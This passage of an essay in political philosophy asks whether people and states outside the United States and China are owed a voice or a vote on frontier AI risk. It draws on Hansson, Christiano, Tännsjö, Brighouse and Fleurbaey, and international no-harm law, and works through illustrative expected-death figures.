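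The atomic test raises a further difficulty, because the atmosphere could not in fact have caught fire. Nobody was physically in danger, just as a dud mine takes away no safe path. Testing on a hunch would still have been wrong because, for all the physicists knew, everyone might die. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. Someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, and he could reasonably say no. "Risk" in premise 1 must likewise mean a possibility of harm that the evidence leaves open, because nobody yet knows whether frontier AI could in fact cause a catastrophe.

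A strict critic could reply that in that case the developer is reckless but the nurse isn't affected. The critic has a point about the word, because Premise 2 is partly a decision to call people "affected" when others gamble with their lives. The premise won't persuade anyone who thinks the nurse has no complaint until she loses the gamble, though probably few people think that about their own lives.

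### Eight million expected deaths

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier AI development over the coming decades carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction. Nobody has measured this risk, and some experts put it higher and others lower. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die) would be about 8.2 million. Roughly 350 million people live in the United States and 1.4 billion in China. About 6.45 million of the expected deaths would be among the 6.45 billion people who live elsewhere, nearly four fifths of the world's population.

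Regulators often treat very small risks of death as too low to worry about. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that these figures describe what people accept and have no scientific basis.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths worldwide | Expected deaths outside the United States and China | Each person's risk, against a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
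|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | 64.5 million | 1,000 times the limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | 6.45 million | 100 times the limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 64,500 | At the limit |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | 6,450 | A tenth of the limit |

Either everyone dies or, far more probably, nobody does, so none of these death tolls is a forecast. Hansson explains that an expected number is a good guide when it covers many separate events, because luck then evens out. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. Extinction can happen only once, so luck can't even out. The 8.2 million is better understood as a measure of how much danger someone is imposing on others.

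It also leaves out who takes the risk and who bears it. As Hansson says, it makes a moral difference whether someone seeking a fortune risks their own life or somebody else's.

The bottom row shows a problem with borrowing a limit from existing safety rules. At 1 in a million, each person's risk is low enough for most regulators to ignore, yet the expected deaths still exceed 8,000. Those limits also don't reflect the fact that if everyone died together, there would be no survivors to rebuild and no later generations. A limit on extinction risk should presumably be stricter than a limit on the risk a factory poses to its neighbours.

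### Where a threshold could lie

Nozick asked how slight a probability of violating someone's rights would violate them. Some probabilities must be too small to do so. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that people in modern societies constantly put one another at risk, so an unqualified right not to be put at risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom. Requiring the consent of everyone exposed would be no better. Hansson points out that you could then veto my driving in your town and I could veto your coal fire, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". So premise 3 can't mean that each exposed person may stop the risk.

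The obvious alternative is to set a fixed minimum probability, but Nozick objected to that too. Traditional theories of rights hold that stealing even a pin wrongs its owner. Since they set no minimum for harm, it's hard to see how they could justify one for probability.

Another practical problem is that a developer can split the risk across many releases. A hundred releases that each carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction add up to a chance of about 1 in 1,000, although each one only just reaches the limit. Saunders expects something like this, with companies taking a new gamble each time their systems become more capable. A useful threshold would have to cover all releases by all developers, which no single company controls.

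In other work, Hansson proposes a solution that starts from a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk. This right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving mostly passes this test, because drivers endanger one another about equally and people who don't drive still benefit from food delivered by lorry. Frontier AI does not pass so easily. The nurse in Lagos exposes nobody in California to a comparable risk, so any justification for exposing her has to come from what she stands to gain.

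She could gain a great deal from frontier AI. About 60 million people die each year, and if it prevented 1% of those deaths, it would save 8.2 million lives in under 14 years. That equals the expected loss of life from a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone alive. Someone living where doctors are scarce might gladly accept that trade. However, the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and it assumes that the new medicines would reach Lagos and that a slower, safer route would not have produced them. Saunders would want the benefits to be perhaps ten times greater than the risks, to allow for errors in the calculation, and he wants independent reviewers to check it.

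None of this gives an exact threshold, but the threshold for a hearing can be much lower than the threshold for a ban. A council that holds a hearing on a chemical plant hasn't decided that the plant is too dangerous to build. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone would justify a hearing on almost any view, and a 1 in a trillion chance probably would not. Nobody can show which figure is closer to the actual risk from AI.

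### Who judges the odds

A developer that puts the risk at one in a trillion can tell the nurse that she isn't exposed and so has no claim. If the developer's estimate settles the matter, it can dismiss her by choosing a low number. But if her own estimate settles it, anyone who imagines a serious enough danger can demand a say in anything. This is the boundary problem again, because people need to agree on who may judge exposure before they can decide who is exposed.

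At present, AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that they do this without democratic deliberation. Saunders describes how this worked inside OpenAI when it was drafting its first rules for dangerous systems. The highest danger level included a system that could help create a new biological threat capable of killing millions. The initial draft did not say whether the company would release a system that it knew had reached this level, and a senior executive asked colleagues whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. After Saunders and others objected, OpenAI promised not to release such a system unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether it had done so, and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

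Saunders thinks that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. OpenAI has since revised those rules, but his worry doesn't depend on their details, or even on greed. He therefore wants such decisions to include people without a conflict of interest and, because the risk is global, people from outside the United States. The host government would not be neutral either, because it wants the tax revenue and the lead over its rivals.

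The developers can reasonably reply that they know their systems far better than Nigeria's health ministry does, and that a vote cannot settle a probability. This is a good reason to listen to them about the size of the risk, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether other people should bear it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, treats these as separate questions, asking who should evaluate a risk and when it is acceptable to impose one on society.

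Outsiders can help even in estimating the size of the risk, because a developer is in a poor position to judge what its own analysis has missed. Hansson notes that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 1 in a million, and an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly mistaken, in which case the true risk would be 1 in 100. The outsider's overall estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

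A sensible rule would let the nurse, or someone speaking for her, take part in the argument about how large the risk is if there is credible evidence of the kind independent experts take seriously. She shouldn't have to prove first that the risk is large. A company whose own rules describe systems that could help kill millions can't reasonably dismiss the possibility as too fanciful to discuss.

To take part, though, she would need information. Australia is a rich country with its own AI safety institute, yet Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Nigeria would be unlikely to be better at discovering such breaches on its own.

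### What developers and host states might owe the exposed

*The Right to AI* (2025) applies the democratic case for participation to systems that influence loans and university admissions. It concludes that citizens must have a right to deliberate on these systems' aims, their use of data and how people can seek redress. An applicant who is refused a loan knows roughly what happened and whom to blame, but the nurse faces only a small chance of a very large harm, and she might be satisfied by any of several things short of a share in the decision.

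The least a developer could owe the nurse is consideration, which means giving her life some weight. Stilz thought a woman owed her rejected suitors the same. But a developer can consider the nurse in private, conclude that she doesn't matter much and carry on without her ever knowing.

Public reasons are harder to fake because the developer would publish its case for going ahead, along with the evidence, and outsiders could look for flaws in it. Saunders's ranking of safety evidence puts an argument that no independent person has examined near the bottom, just above "vibes". But a developer can't safely publish everything it knows about making viruses, and it could ignore even a devastating objection.

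Careful regulation by the host state might protect the nurse more in practice than a voice would. If American inspectors were excellent and could stop a dangerous training run, she would have much less to complain about, whether or not she had a voice. But she can't vote out a US government that regulates badly, as Americans can, so her safety would depend on that government continuing to care about people who can't make it do so.

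One advantage of compensation is that nobody has to agree on the odds beforehand, because a developer that expects to pay for any damage has its own reasons to be careful. This could work well for something like the Medicare breach, but it stops working when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. If each life is arbitrarily valued at $1 million, a company worth $1 trillion is bankrupt after a million deaths. Further deaths cost its owners nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit makes them no more careful about killing a billion people than about killing a million. If a tenth of humanity died, compensation would come to $820 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. After an extinction, nobody would be left to claim compensation, order it or pay it.

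The developer could instead pay people before any harm occurs. At the same value per life and a 1 in 1,000 risk, each person alive should get $1,000 now, or $8.2 trillion in total, which is more than any company could pay. Free medicines or cheap access to AI might cover some of it. But economists usually value a reduction in risk by what people would pay for it, and poor people can pay less, so this method would make it cheapest to endanger the poorest. Payment also doesn't make the exchange voluntary if the developer imposes the risk first and sets the price afterwards. The developer can only find out whether the nurse would accept $1,000 by asking her.

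The remaining possibility is a claim to a share in the decision itself. If everyone had an equal vote, the 6.45 billion people outside the two main frontier states could easily outvote the people inside them. But being in danger doesn't obviously entitle the nurse to a vote, and a vote might not protect her. One vote in billions gives her no control over what happens, as Stilz argued, and the majority might well choose the medicines and the risk despite her objections. A hearing would add what public reasons lack, someone who has to reply, without requiring a worldwide ballot. So premise 3 makes a fairly good case for a voice, provided that it comes with information and an answer, but a much weaker case for a vote.

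### The duty not to harm other states

International law has dealt with a smaller version of this problem for nearly a century. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. It ordered Canada to pay and set limits on how the smelter could operate. The International Court of Justice widened the rule in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call this the no-harm duty, and the Court applied it to the climate in a 2025 opinion.

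The duty is to take reasonable care, so a state that regulates diligently does not break it just because something goes wrong. The Trail case suggests that a frontier state could not excuse itself by saying the developer is a private company.

Risks count as well as injuries. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on preventing harm across borders from hazardous activities. They expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is a fair description of what people fear from frontier AI. But they cover only harm with physical consequences, which would include a pandemic but probably not the Medicare breach. A host state could also argue that whoever misused the model caused the harm, not the company that trained it.

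Under the draft articles, the host state should assess the risk, notify the states it may affect and consult them about prevention. If they can't agree, the host state may go ahead, but it must still take the other states' interests into account. The articles aren't a treaty, although some parts reflect duties that courts already recognise.

Courts have reached a similar conclusion. France wanted to divert water from Lake Lanoux, which feeds a river that flows into Spain, and Spain argued that France needed its agreement. In 1957 an arbitral tribunal held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and give its interests reasonable weight, but that Spain had no veto. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising pulp mills on their shared river. The court did not find that Uruguay had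 polluted the river unlawfully, and the mill that was already operating stayed open.

So the no-harm duty entitles other states to notice, consultation and some weight in the host state's reasoning, as well as a complaint after the event. This is close to a voice but well short of a vote. In practice they may get only the complaint, because the Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but a country in Australia's position has no part in it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an agent would be a likely trigger for such a warning.

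Druzin and colleagues argue for a firmer duty, based on the precautionary principle. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat. They argue that this principle, together with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI now, whatever the exact odds of extinction. A host state could then no longer use the dispute over probability as an excuse for doing nothing. But lawyers disagree about how far the principle binds anyone. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule, and in 2011 judges at the Law of the Sea tribunal saw only a trend in that direction. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, they describe a duty to take care, which a frontier state could fulfil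 without consulting anybody.

The no-harm duty requires consultation only between governments. If a frontier state ignored this duty, a nurse in Lagos could not bring a case and would have to rely on Nigeria, which might decide not to bring one.

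## Why the claim of persons should pass to states

Under premise 4, states may exercise a say that belongs in the first place to persons. The Nigerian government may therefore speak for the nurse in Lagos about frontier AI, even though nobody in it has asked her. Diplomats take this step whenever they talk about countries being at risk, so it is easy to miss. But it needs a justification, because viruses infect people rather than countries. If the all-affected principle gives the nurse a claim, somebody has to explain how that claim passes to her government.

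### What states can do that other bodies can't

The claim should pass to states partly for practical reasons. If Nigeria agrees to share reports of AI incidents, it can pass a law that makes Nigerian banks report them, whereas a charity can only ask. States also already have seats in the UN, so nobody needs to invent a way of choosing delegates, and there is no worldwide electorate to choose anyone else. Individuals have no direct say in how governments make global rules, a gap that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* calls the global democratic deficit.

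But a representative isn't rightful just because it is convenient. A mobile phone company with customers all over Nigeria could poll them by text message, but that wouldn't entitle it to speak for them in Geneva.

In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano offers a moral reason for using states. He starts from the view that every person counts equally, wherever they live. An international decision is legitimate, in his sense, if people have a duty to comply with it because of how it was made, whatever they think of its content. A promise to meet a friend for lunch creates the same kind of duty, even if the lunch doesn't matter. Christiano argues that legitimacy comes mainly from the consent of states, because states are still by far the most important means of making large-scale power accountable to ordinary people. Campaign groups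 help, but they don't have the power to decide.

On this view, a state matters because of what it does for the people in it. But Christiano's rule of consent protects those whom an agreement will bind, and a developer can endanger the nurse without any agreement, so Nigeria has nothing to refuse. If anything, the rule helps the United States, which could decline to sign a treaty on AI safety. Only Christiano's argument about accountability carries over to premise 4.

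Christiano does limit the right to refuse. Some aims are morally mandatory for all states, including international security and the avoidance of global environmental catastrophe. A state that stays out of an agreement needed for such an aim owes the others an explanation. The explanation can be mistaken, but it must fall within reasonable disagreement, and it can't go against the vast majority of scientific opinion or amount to free-riding. Without an acceptable explanation, the others may pressure the state and in some cases coerce it. AI isn't on Christiano's list, but preventing mass death surely belongs with security. A frontier state that rejected a treaty on testing would then owe Nigeria its reasons, although acceptable reasons would be easier to find because experts disagree about the size of the risk.

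Besides ruling out threats and fraud, Christiano wants the bargaining to be fair. In a single exchange between two people, he thinks both must have equal access to the information that bears on their interests and an equal opportunity to refuse. He admits that he has no complete account of how to apply this to states, but Nigeria would clearly have neither in a negotiation over frontier AI. It depends on the developers for most of what it knows about their models, and walking out would leave it just as exposed to the risk.

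A state's consent can mean little when refusing is a bad option. According to a note in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), poor countries' consent to the new trade rules of 1986–94 was nominal because their alternatives were so unattractive. The legal scholar Samantha Besson likewise requires that states express their consent in a free, fair and informed way. A seat for Nigeria would therefore do the nurse little good if Nigeria's delegate had to rely entirely on what the developers said.

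### A seat that doesn't depend on being affected

Even if states may represent their people, it doesn't follow that each state needs its own seat. The island states of the Caribbean could share one delegate, who would express much the same fears about an engineered pandemic as separate delegates would. This would satisfy Premise 4 without giving Barbados its own seat.

The usual reason for giving each state a seat is sovereign equality, the legal principle that all states have the same standing in international law, however small or weak they are. The UN Charter lists it first among the UN's principles. It is a separate ground for inclusion from the all-affected principle, because a state doesn't have to show that a decision affects it. Mongolia has no coast, but it could take part in negotiating the UN's convention on the law of the sea. Similarly, a government that dismisses catastrophic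 AI risk has as much right to a seat at the Global Dialogue as one that is very worried about it.

This fills the gap in the argument, but only for bodies open to all states. Sovereign equality didn't oblige Britain to invite every state to the Bletchley summit, and it doesn't oblige the United States and China to let a third government into their dialogue. It also protects the frontier states. If each state governs its own territory, the United States can tell Nigeria that the rules for Californian developers are an American matter, subject to whatever the no-harm duty requires.

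States differ so much in population that treating them equally does not treat people equally. This is one of Christiano's two objections to deciding international questions by one state, one vote. The other is that a majority of states could impose laws that don't fit a country's legal system and so damage the institutions through which its people hold power to account. Counting people instead of states would not solve the second problem. If the Chinese and the Vietnamese voted together on matters that concern both, the Chinese could always outvote the Vietnamese, and Vietnam would struggle to govern itself. Christiano therefore prefers agreements that each society accepts as a whole. However, neither objection counts against giving every state a voice, because a voice, unlike a vote, imposes nothing on anyone.

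### Governments that don't speak for their people

In *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, Álvarez describes Christiano's model as a double aggregation. States pool the claims of individuals, and international bodies then draw their authority from the consent of states. Christiano accepts that much can go wrong at the first stage. He says that consenting states must be highly representative of their people, which rules out many governments, including China's.

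Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, think this is a good reason to stop relying on state consent as the test of legitimacy. Many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' human rights, so it is hard to see how their agreement could give an institution the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane don't think the consent of democracies alone is enough either, and they consider it unrealistic to hold global institutions to the democratic standards that people apply to states. They do require, among other things, that an institution be open to outside criticism, so that it keeps revising its goals. They don't think everyone affected must take part, at least for now.

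Their view seriously challenges every state's claim to a voice. Suppose a small body of experts set safety rules for frontier AI, published its evidence and changed its rules when outsiders found mistakes. By this standard, it might have the right to set those rules without a Nigerian member. But somebody would still have to find the mistakes that matter in Lagos and press the experts to correct them. A government with lawyers and scientists can do that much better than a nurse can, even if it has no right to decide the outcome.

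Excluding unelected governments would cause serious problems in any case. People who already have no say at home would lose their only representative abroad, and an agreement without China would not cover the AI developers in Hangzhou.

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, draw a distinction with technology companies in mind that also helps here. They call an actor a "democratic agent" only if the people it decides for have authorised it. Citizens can do this directly, as when Europeans elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when their elected governments appoint the European Commission. An "agent of democracy" merely strengthens democratic values such as transparency, without anyone's authorisation.

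A Nigerian delegate appointed by an elected government is a democratic agent if the elections are fair. A delegate from a military junta is not, but he could still be an agent of democracy if he demanded that developers publish their safety evidence. This may be enough to give him a voice, because his speech commits nobody at home to anything, but it isn't enough to let him sign a treaty that would bind people who never chose him. The junta presumably fears a pandemic as much as its subjects do, so their interests overlap more than usual on survival. But it could keep quiet in exchange for a data centre or surveillance software, and its subjects couldn't vote it out.

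Elected governments can also neglect some of their people. One might bargain for help in protecting the capital's power grid and get nothing for a remote region whose people vote for the opposition. The Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, are a small minority in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, so four governments can claim to speak for them without depending on their votes.

### People not yet born

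Human extinction would also prevent everyone who would have come later from being born, possibly many times the number of people alive now. If those people count as affected, the all-affected principle requires them to take part in decisions about frontier AI, which they can't do. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö tries to save the principle by arguing that political decisions don't affect distant future people.

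His argument rests on the fact that any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that three centuries after a country chose between two economic policies, probably nobody living there would have been born under the other policy. Suppose a woman alive in 2326 would never have existed if governments had regulated AI more strictly in 2026. If her life is worth living, she can't complain that lax regulation made her worse off. The people who would have lived instead don't exist, so they can't complain either. If humanity went extinct, no later people would exist, and Tännsjö finds it hard to believe that failing to bring people into existence affects them.

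Audiences have often objected to Tännsjö that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in not living next to badly stored nuclear waste. He answers that each of them will owe their existence to the decision to store it badly, so none of them individually has an interest in that decision having gone the other way. He doubts that they can share an interest that none of them has.

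One reply is that people can have a complaint without being worse off than they would otherwise have been. Imagine that a frontier model released next year leads, a century later, to the poisoning of a city's water, which ruins a woman's kidneys. Her great-grandparents met at a conference about the model, so she would not exist without the release, but it would be strange to tell her that the release never affected her. On this view, people have a complaint if a decision leaves them below some decent level, even if they could not have had a better life. Tännsjö knows of this idea but thinks it changes the meaning of "affect". That is fair, although the word already has to stretch to cover people who run a risk and escape unharmed. The more serious weakness is that the reply doesn't help with extinction, because no one would be born afterwards to have a complaint.

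Tännsjö is probably right that the all-affected principle gives no say to people who will never exist. But states can have a claim without counting the unborn. Tännsjö accepts that decisions can affect children and perhaps a further generation or two, and most victims of an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would be people who are already alive. About two billion people are now under 15 and can't vote anywhere, so they depend on others to speak for them.

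Some theorists would reserve seats in parliaments for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö objects that the unborn couldn't hold these representatives to account, and that it isn't clear whom the representatives would represent. Suppose one policy leads to ten billion very happy people and another to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Representatives of whoever ends up existing would approve of either policy. If all possible people had representatives, the eleven billion would outvote the ten billion. Giving more votes to people with more to gain would change the result in that example, but a large enough population with lives barely worth living would still outvote any smaller, happier population. Tännsjö can accept this conclusion, but he expects that many people can't.

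He would rather have the living vote on what is morally right than on what is in anyone's interest. The mathematics behind this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. This suggests a reason to include many governments as extra judges rather than as possible victims. But governments that all rely on the same test results from the same few developers are hardly independent, so adding another hundred might improve the verdict very little.

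### Assemblies and direct standing

The most ambitious way to hear people without going through their governments is a world assembly that individuals elect. Oxford University Press' *Global Democracy* (2019), a case study that accompanies a politics textbook, describes one that would make law on a limited set of issues and have a representative for every million people, or about 6,500 in all. The nurse would have the same vote as an engineer in San Francisco, and so would people whose governments don't let them choose their rulers. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would have to share a representative.

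The case study raises three problems. The first is that people are entitled to an equal say only if they have roughly equal stakes, and in most international matters they don't. This is much less serious for extinction, though the problem would return once the assembly discussed who should pay for prevention. The second is that some regions might lose vote after vote. An assembly could make this problem better or worse, since a group that always loses at home might find allies abroad. The third and most damaging is that the world has few of the parties, unions and news media that help voters follow what their representatives are doing. Even the European Union has no mass parties of its own. An assembly that nobody watches would leave elites in charge with hardly any check on them.

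An assembly of sitting members of parliament would be easier to set up, and the Council of Europe already has one. Such an assembly would add opposition parties, which a foreign minister doesn't represent. But it would leave out groups too small to elect anybody, and members from countries without free elections would mostly repeat their government's position.

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A global one with 100 members discussed the climate around the time of the UN's 2021 Glasgow summit. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the whole world to discuss frontier AI, they could expect about 79 from outside the United States and China, including about three Nigerians. The chance of drawing a Barbadian would be about 1 in 300. The members would have time to learn about the subject and no election to win. Tännsjö would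 trust such groups with a great deal, and suggests that 15 people picked at random could choose who writes a constitution. But nobody has authorised the members to decide for others, and nobody can remove them. A member from a dictatorship might also be afraid to speak freely, and whoever picked the expert witnesses would strongly influence the result.

Exposed groups could instead have standing of their own. In the Arctic Council, six Indigenous organisations have a right to full consultation, while the eight member states take the decisions. This helps people whom governments tend to overlook, but only if they have an organisation, which a farmer in Malawi may not. Deciding who qualifies is also harder when a danger threatens nearly everyone. A nurses' federation would have a good case for standing in a discussion of engineered viruses, but so would dozens of other bodies.

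All of these would be useful additions, but they would depend on states for money, access to official meetings or legal effect. Erman and Furendal's example of an organisation that has gained real authority is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors how the laws of war are applied. States gave it that mandate in the Geneva Conventions.

### Whether "we, the peoples" can govern AI

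Democratic theorists have only recently begun to study global AI governance in these terms. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) complain that most normative work focuses on which rules would prevent bad outcomes and neglects who makes them. For example, Google and the EU both specify that AI should not reinforce biases, but which of them sets this rule, and by what authority, may matter a great deal for democratic legitimacy. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish between access to political power, where the people affected should have a say, and the exercise of that power, which may have to be effective, transparent and accountable. In their view, people can have this say directly, through open consultation, or indirectly, through representatives. A claim made through a state can therefore meet their standard, as long as the state represents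 the people in it.

The value of this indirect say depends on what democracy is for, a question that Erman and Furendal (2025) treat as decisive in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A competent Nigerian delegate could do a good deal for the nurse if democracy is meant to protect people's interests, but gives her almost nothing if it is meant to let people rule themselves, because she didn't choose the delegate and has never heard of the forum.

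Chesterman (2026) raises a different worry in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a 600-page book on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. He counts more than 400 uses of the word "we" in the book and asks who this "we" is. He suspects that the larger mistake may be to assume that "we, the peoples", the opening words of the UN Charter, can govern AI at all. His point is that private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, and he doesn't question whether governments speak for their people. Nor does he dismiss the UN, since he was principal researcher for its advisory body on AI when it drafted its 2024 report.

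He illustrates this with the Global Digital Compact. The states that adopted it committed to bringing their own digital laws into line with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Erman and Furendal also think such soft measures fall short. They argue in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026) that AI governance needs robust legal frameworks to be both effective and legitimate.

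Chesterman doesn't conclude that states are powerless, and his examples show that some are not. American export controls have restricted who can buy the advanced chips that frontier models need. The Biden administration extended those controls to the weights of certain models (the learned numbers that make a model work), though the next administration declined to enforce the rule. A government that can do this can also regulate a developer on its own territory if it wants to. So Chesterman's doubt applies most strongly to governments that host no frontier developer. The nurse's claim has to pass from her to Nigeria, then to Washington or Beijing, and then to a company.

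## Whether some states have too little at stake to deserve a say

An official in Washington could accept that Nigeria speaks for the nurse and still doubt that Nigeria deserves much of a say. Suppose the world's governments voted on a one-year pause in training frontier models. The United States and China would lose revenue, jobs and perhaps a military lead. Most of the other 191 governments host no frontier developer, so they would lose little by voting for the pause. A government that loses nothing has no reason to ask whether the benefits of a pause justify the losses to others, and the majority might order one to remove a tiny danger.

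This argument has a basis in principle, not only in the interests of powerful states. According to the textbook case study from Oxford University Press, people should have an equal say only if their stakes are roughly equal, and fellow citizens usually meet this condition because the same laws govern nearly all their basic interests. Stakes vary much more between states. World trade, for instance, accounts for 10–15% of some economies and 60–70% of others. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, concludes that equal votes seem inappropriate between states with such different stakes, because power ought to be proportionate to stakes. If so, giving Barbados and the United States equal votes on a pause would be unfair to Americans, even if Barbados voted in good faith.

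### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* defends this idea, arguing that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects her interests. Interests here means how well her life goes, so money counts only as far as it affects that, and feeling strongly about a question is not enough. Equal votes in a national election are a special case of this principle, because citizens have roughly equal stakes in the result. People with no stake get no vote, which is why residents of Lyon don't vote on bus routes in Lille.

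Brighouse and Fleurbaey appeal partly to respect and autonomy. If a whole country voted on whether one village could keep its school, each villager would have an equal vote, but strangers would decide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also have a mathematical argument. Suppose three neighbours vote on building a wall. Two would each gain one unit of well-being and the third would lose five. With equal votes, the neighbours approve the wall by two to one, although it does more harm than good. If each vote is weighted by how much the voter would gain or lose, they reject it by five to two.

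Their theorem generalises this. In a choice between options x and y, person i's vote has the weight |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|, where Iᵢ(x) measures how well x serves her interests and f can give extra importance to gains and losses for people who are badly off. If everyone votes in her own interest, the weighted majority always chooses the option with the higher total of f(I). People still need to vote, because others may know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option she prefers.

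A frontier state would find the principle awkward to rely on. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for experts, because knowing more about a subject gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. Understanding AI better than Malawi does therefore wouldn't entitle the United States to a larger say, though its experts could try to persuade Malawi. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also think the principle calls for some kind of world government, since so many decisions now have worldwide consequences.

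### Three ways to weight a vote

Angell and Huseby compare three criteria for allocating votes according to people's stakes. Under the Independent Proportionality Criterion, a person's voting weight is proportional to how much the decision affects her compared with everyone else affected. Her votes on other matters make no difference.

The Equal Quantum Criterion comes from *Double Voting* (Goodin and Tanasoca 2014). It gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Someone with property in both Australia and the United States might cast half a vote in each. The third criterion is Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version, which Angell and Huseby call the Prioritarian Criterion. It adjusts people's weights according to how well off they are from the viewpoint of social justice.

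Angell and Huseby favour Independent Proportionality because they think the point of the all-affected principle is to give people control over their own lives. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. If their votes count equally, all three proposals fail and everyone loses the one she cares about most, whereas all three pass if votes are weighted in proportion to stakes.

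One objection to the Equal Quantum Criterion is that it equalises voting power for its own sake. For example, Albert votes in France and Brita votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia and starts visiting, so Australia's border rules now affect both equally. But France is more powerful than Sweden, so Albert's vote there already gives him more power over the world. To equalise their power, the criterion would have to give his vote on the Australian rules less weight than Brita's, which seems unfair to him.

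They make two good points against the Prioritarian Criterion. Badly off people may use their extra votes to support unjust policies, and the criterion builds in one theory of justice when people ought to decide together which theory to follow. They seem mistaken, though, in objecting that the criterion gives two equally well-off people equal weight even when a decision affects one hugely and the other barely. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula measures the difference between the options for each person, so the person barely affected would get a much smaller weight.

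For the worst AI risks, the choice of criterion makes little difference to the objection. If a decision could kill both the nurse in Lagos and a software engineer in San Francisco, none of the three criteria gives the engineer more weight. Independent Proportionality gives them equal weight if only their lives are at stake. The Prioritarian Criterion gives the nurse more if she is worse off. The Equal Quantum Criterion probably also gives her more, because the engineer already has a vote in a very powerful state.

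### What each side could lose

Suppose a bakery on the ground floor of a block of flats has an old oven that might set the building on fire, and the residents are about to vote on closing the bakery for a month of repairs. All of them have a stake in the vote, because they sleep above the oven and eat the baker's bread. The baker is therefore wrong to protest that only she has anything at stake because only she would lose a month's income.

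The objection to giving small states a say rests on the same mistake, which is to count only the burden of restraint as a stake. People also have a stake in avoiding a catastrophe and in the benefits that a pause would delay.

Everyone would die in an extinction, so each state's exposure is proportional to its population. Nearly four fifths of the victims would live outside the United States and China. Smaller catastrophes would harm states less evenly. An engineered virus would probably kill a larger share of people where hospitals are scarce, while a failure of payment networks would do the most damage where hardly anyone carries cash.

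The cost of restraint would fall mainly on the two frontier states, through their developers, investors, workers and tax revenue. Each government would also worry about its security if it paused and the other didn't. Other countries would bear some of the cost too, such as the Netherlands, which sells chipmaking machines, and South Korea, which sells memory chips.

A pause would delay new medicines, cheaper legal advice and better teaching. The richest and most populous countries would probably lose most in total, but the loss per person might be greater where doctors and teachers are scarce, if the new tools would have reached people there. So if Nigeria voted for a pause, Nigerians would be giving up some chance of better medical treatment in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

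It's also debatable how much a developer's lost profits should count. Angell and Huseby deny that the strength of an interest is determined by the amount of money at stake. A few poor people about to lose a place important to their traditional way of life could have more at stake than a billionaire who has invested in it. They also assume that some moral filter excludes interests in harming others. Developers don't want to harm anyone, so this filter wouldn't exclude their profits. But their claim to those profits may still be weak, just as a baker has only a weak claim to income that depends on endangering her neighbours. The example below therefore favours the objection by counting the whole cost of a pause.

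### An example with three states

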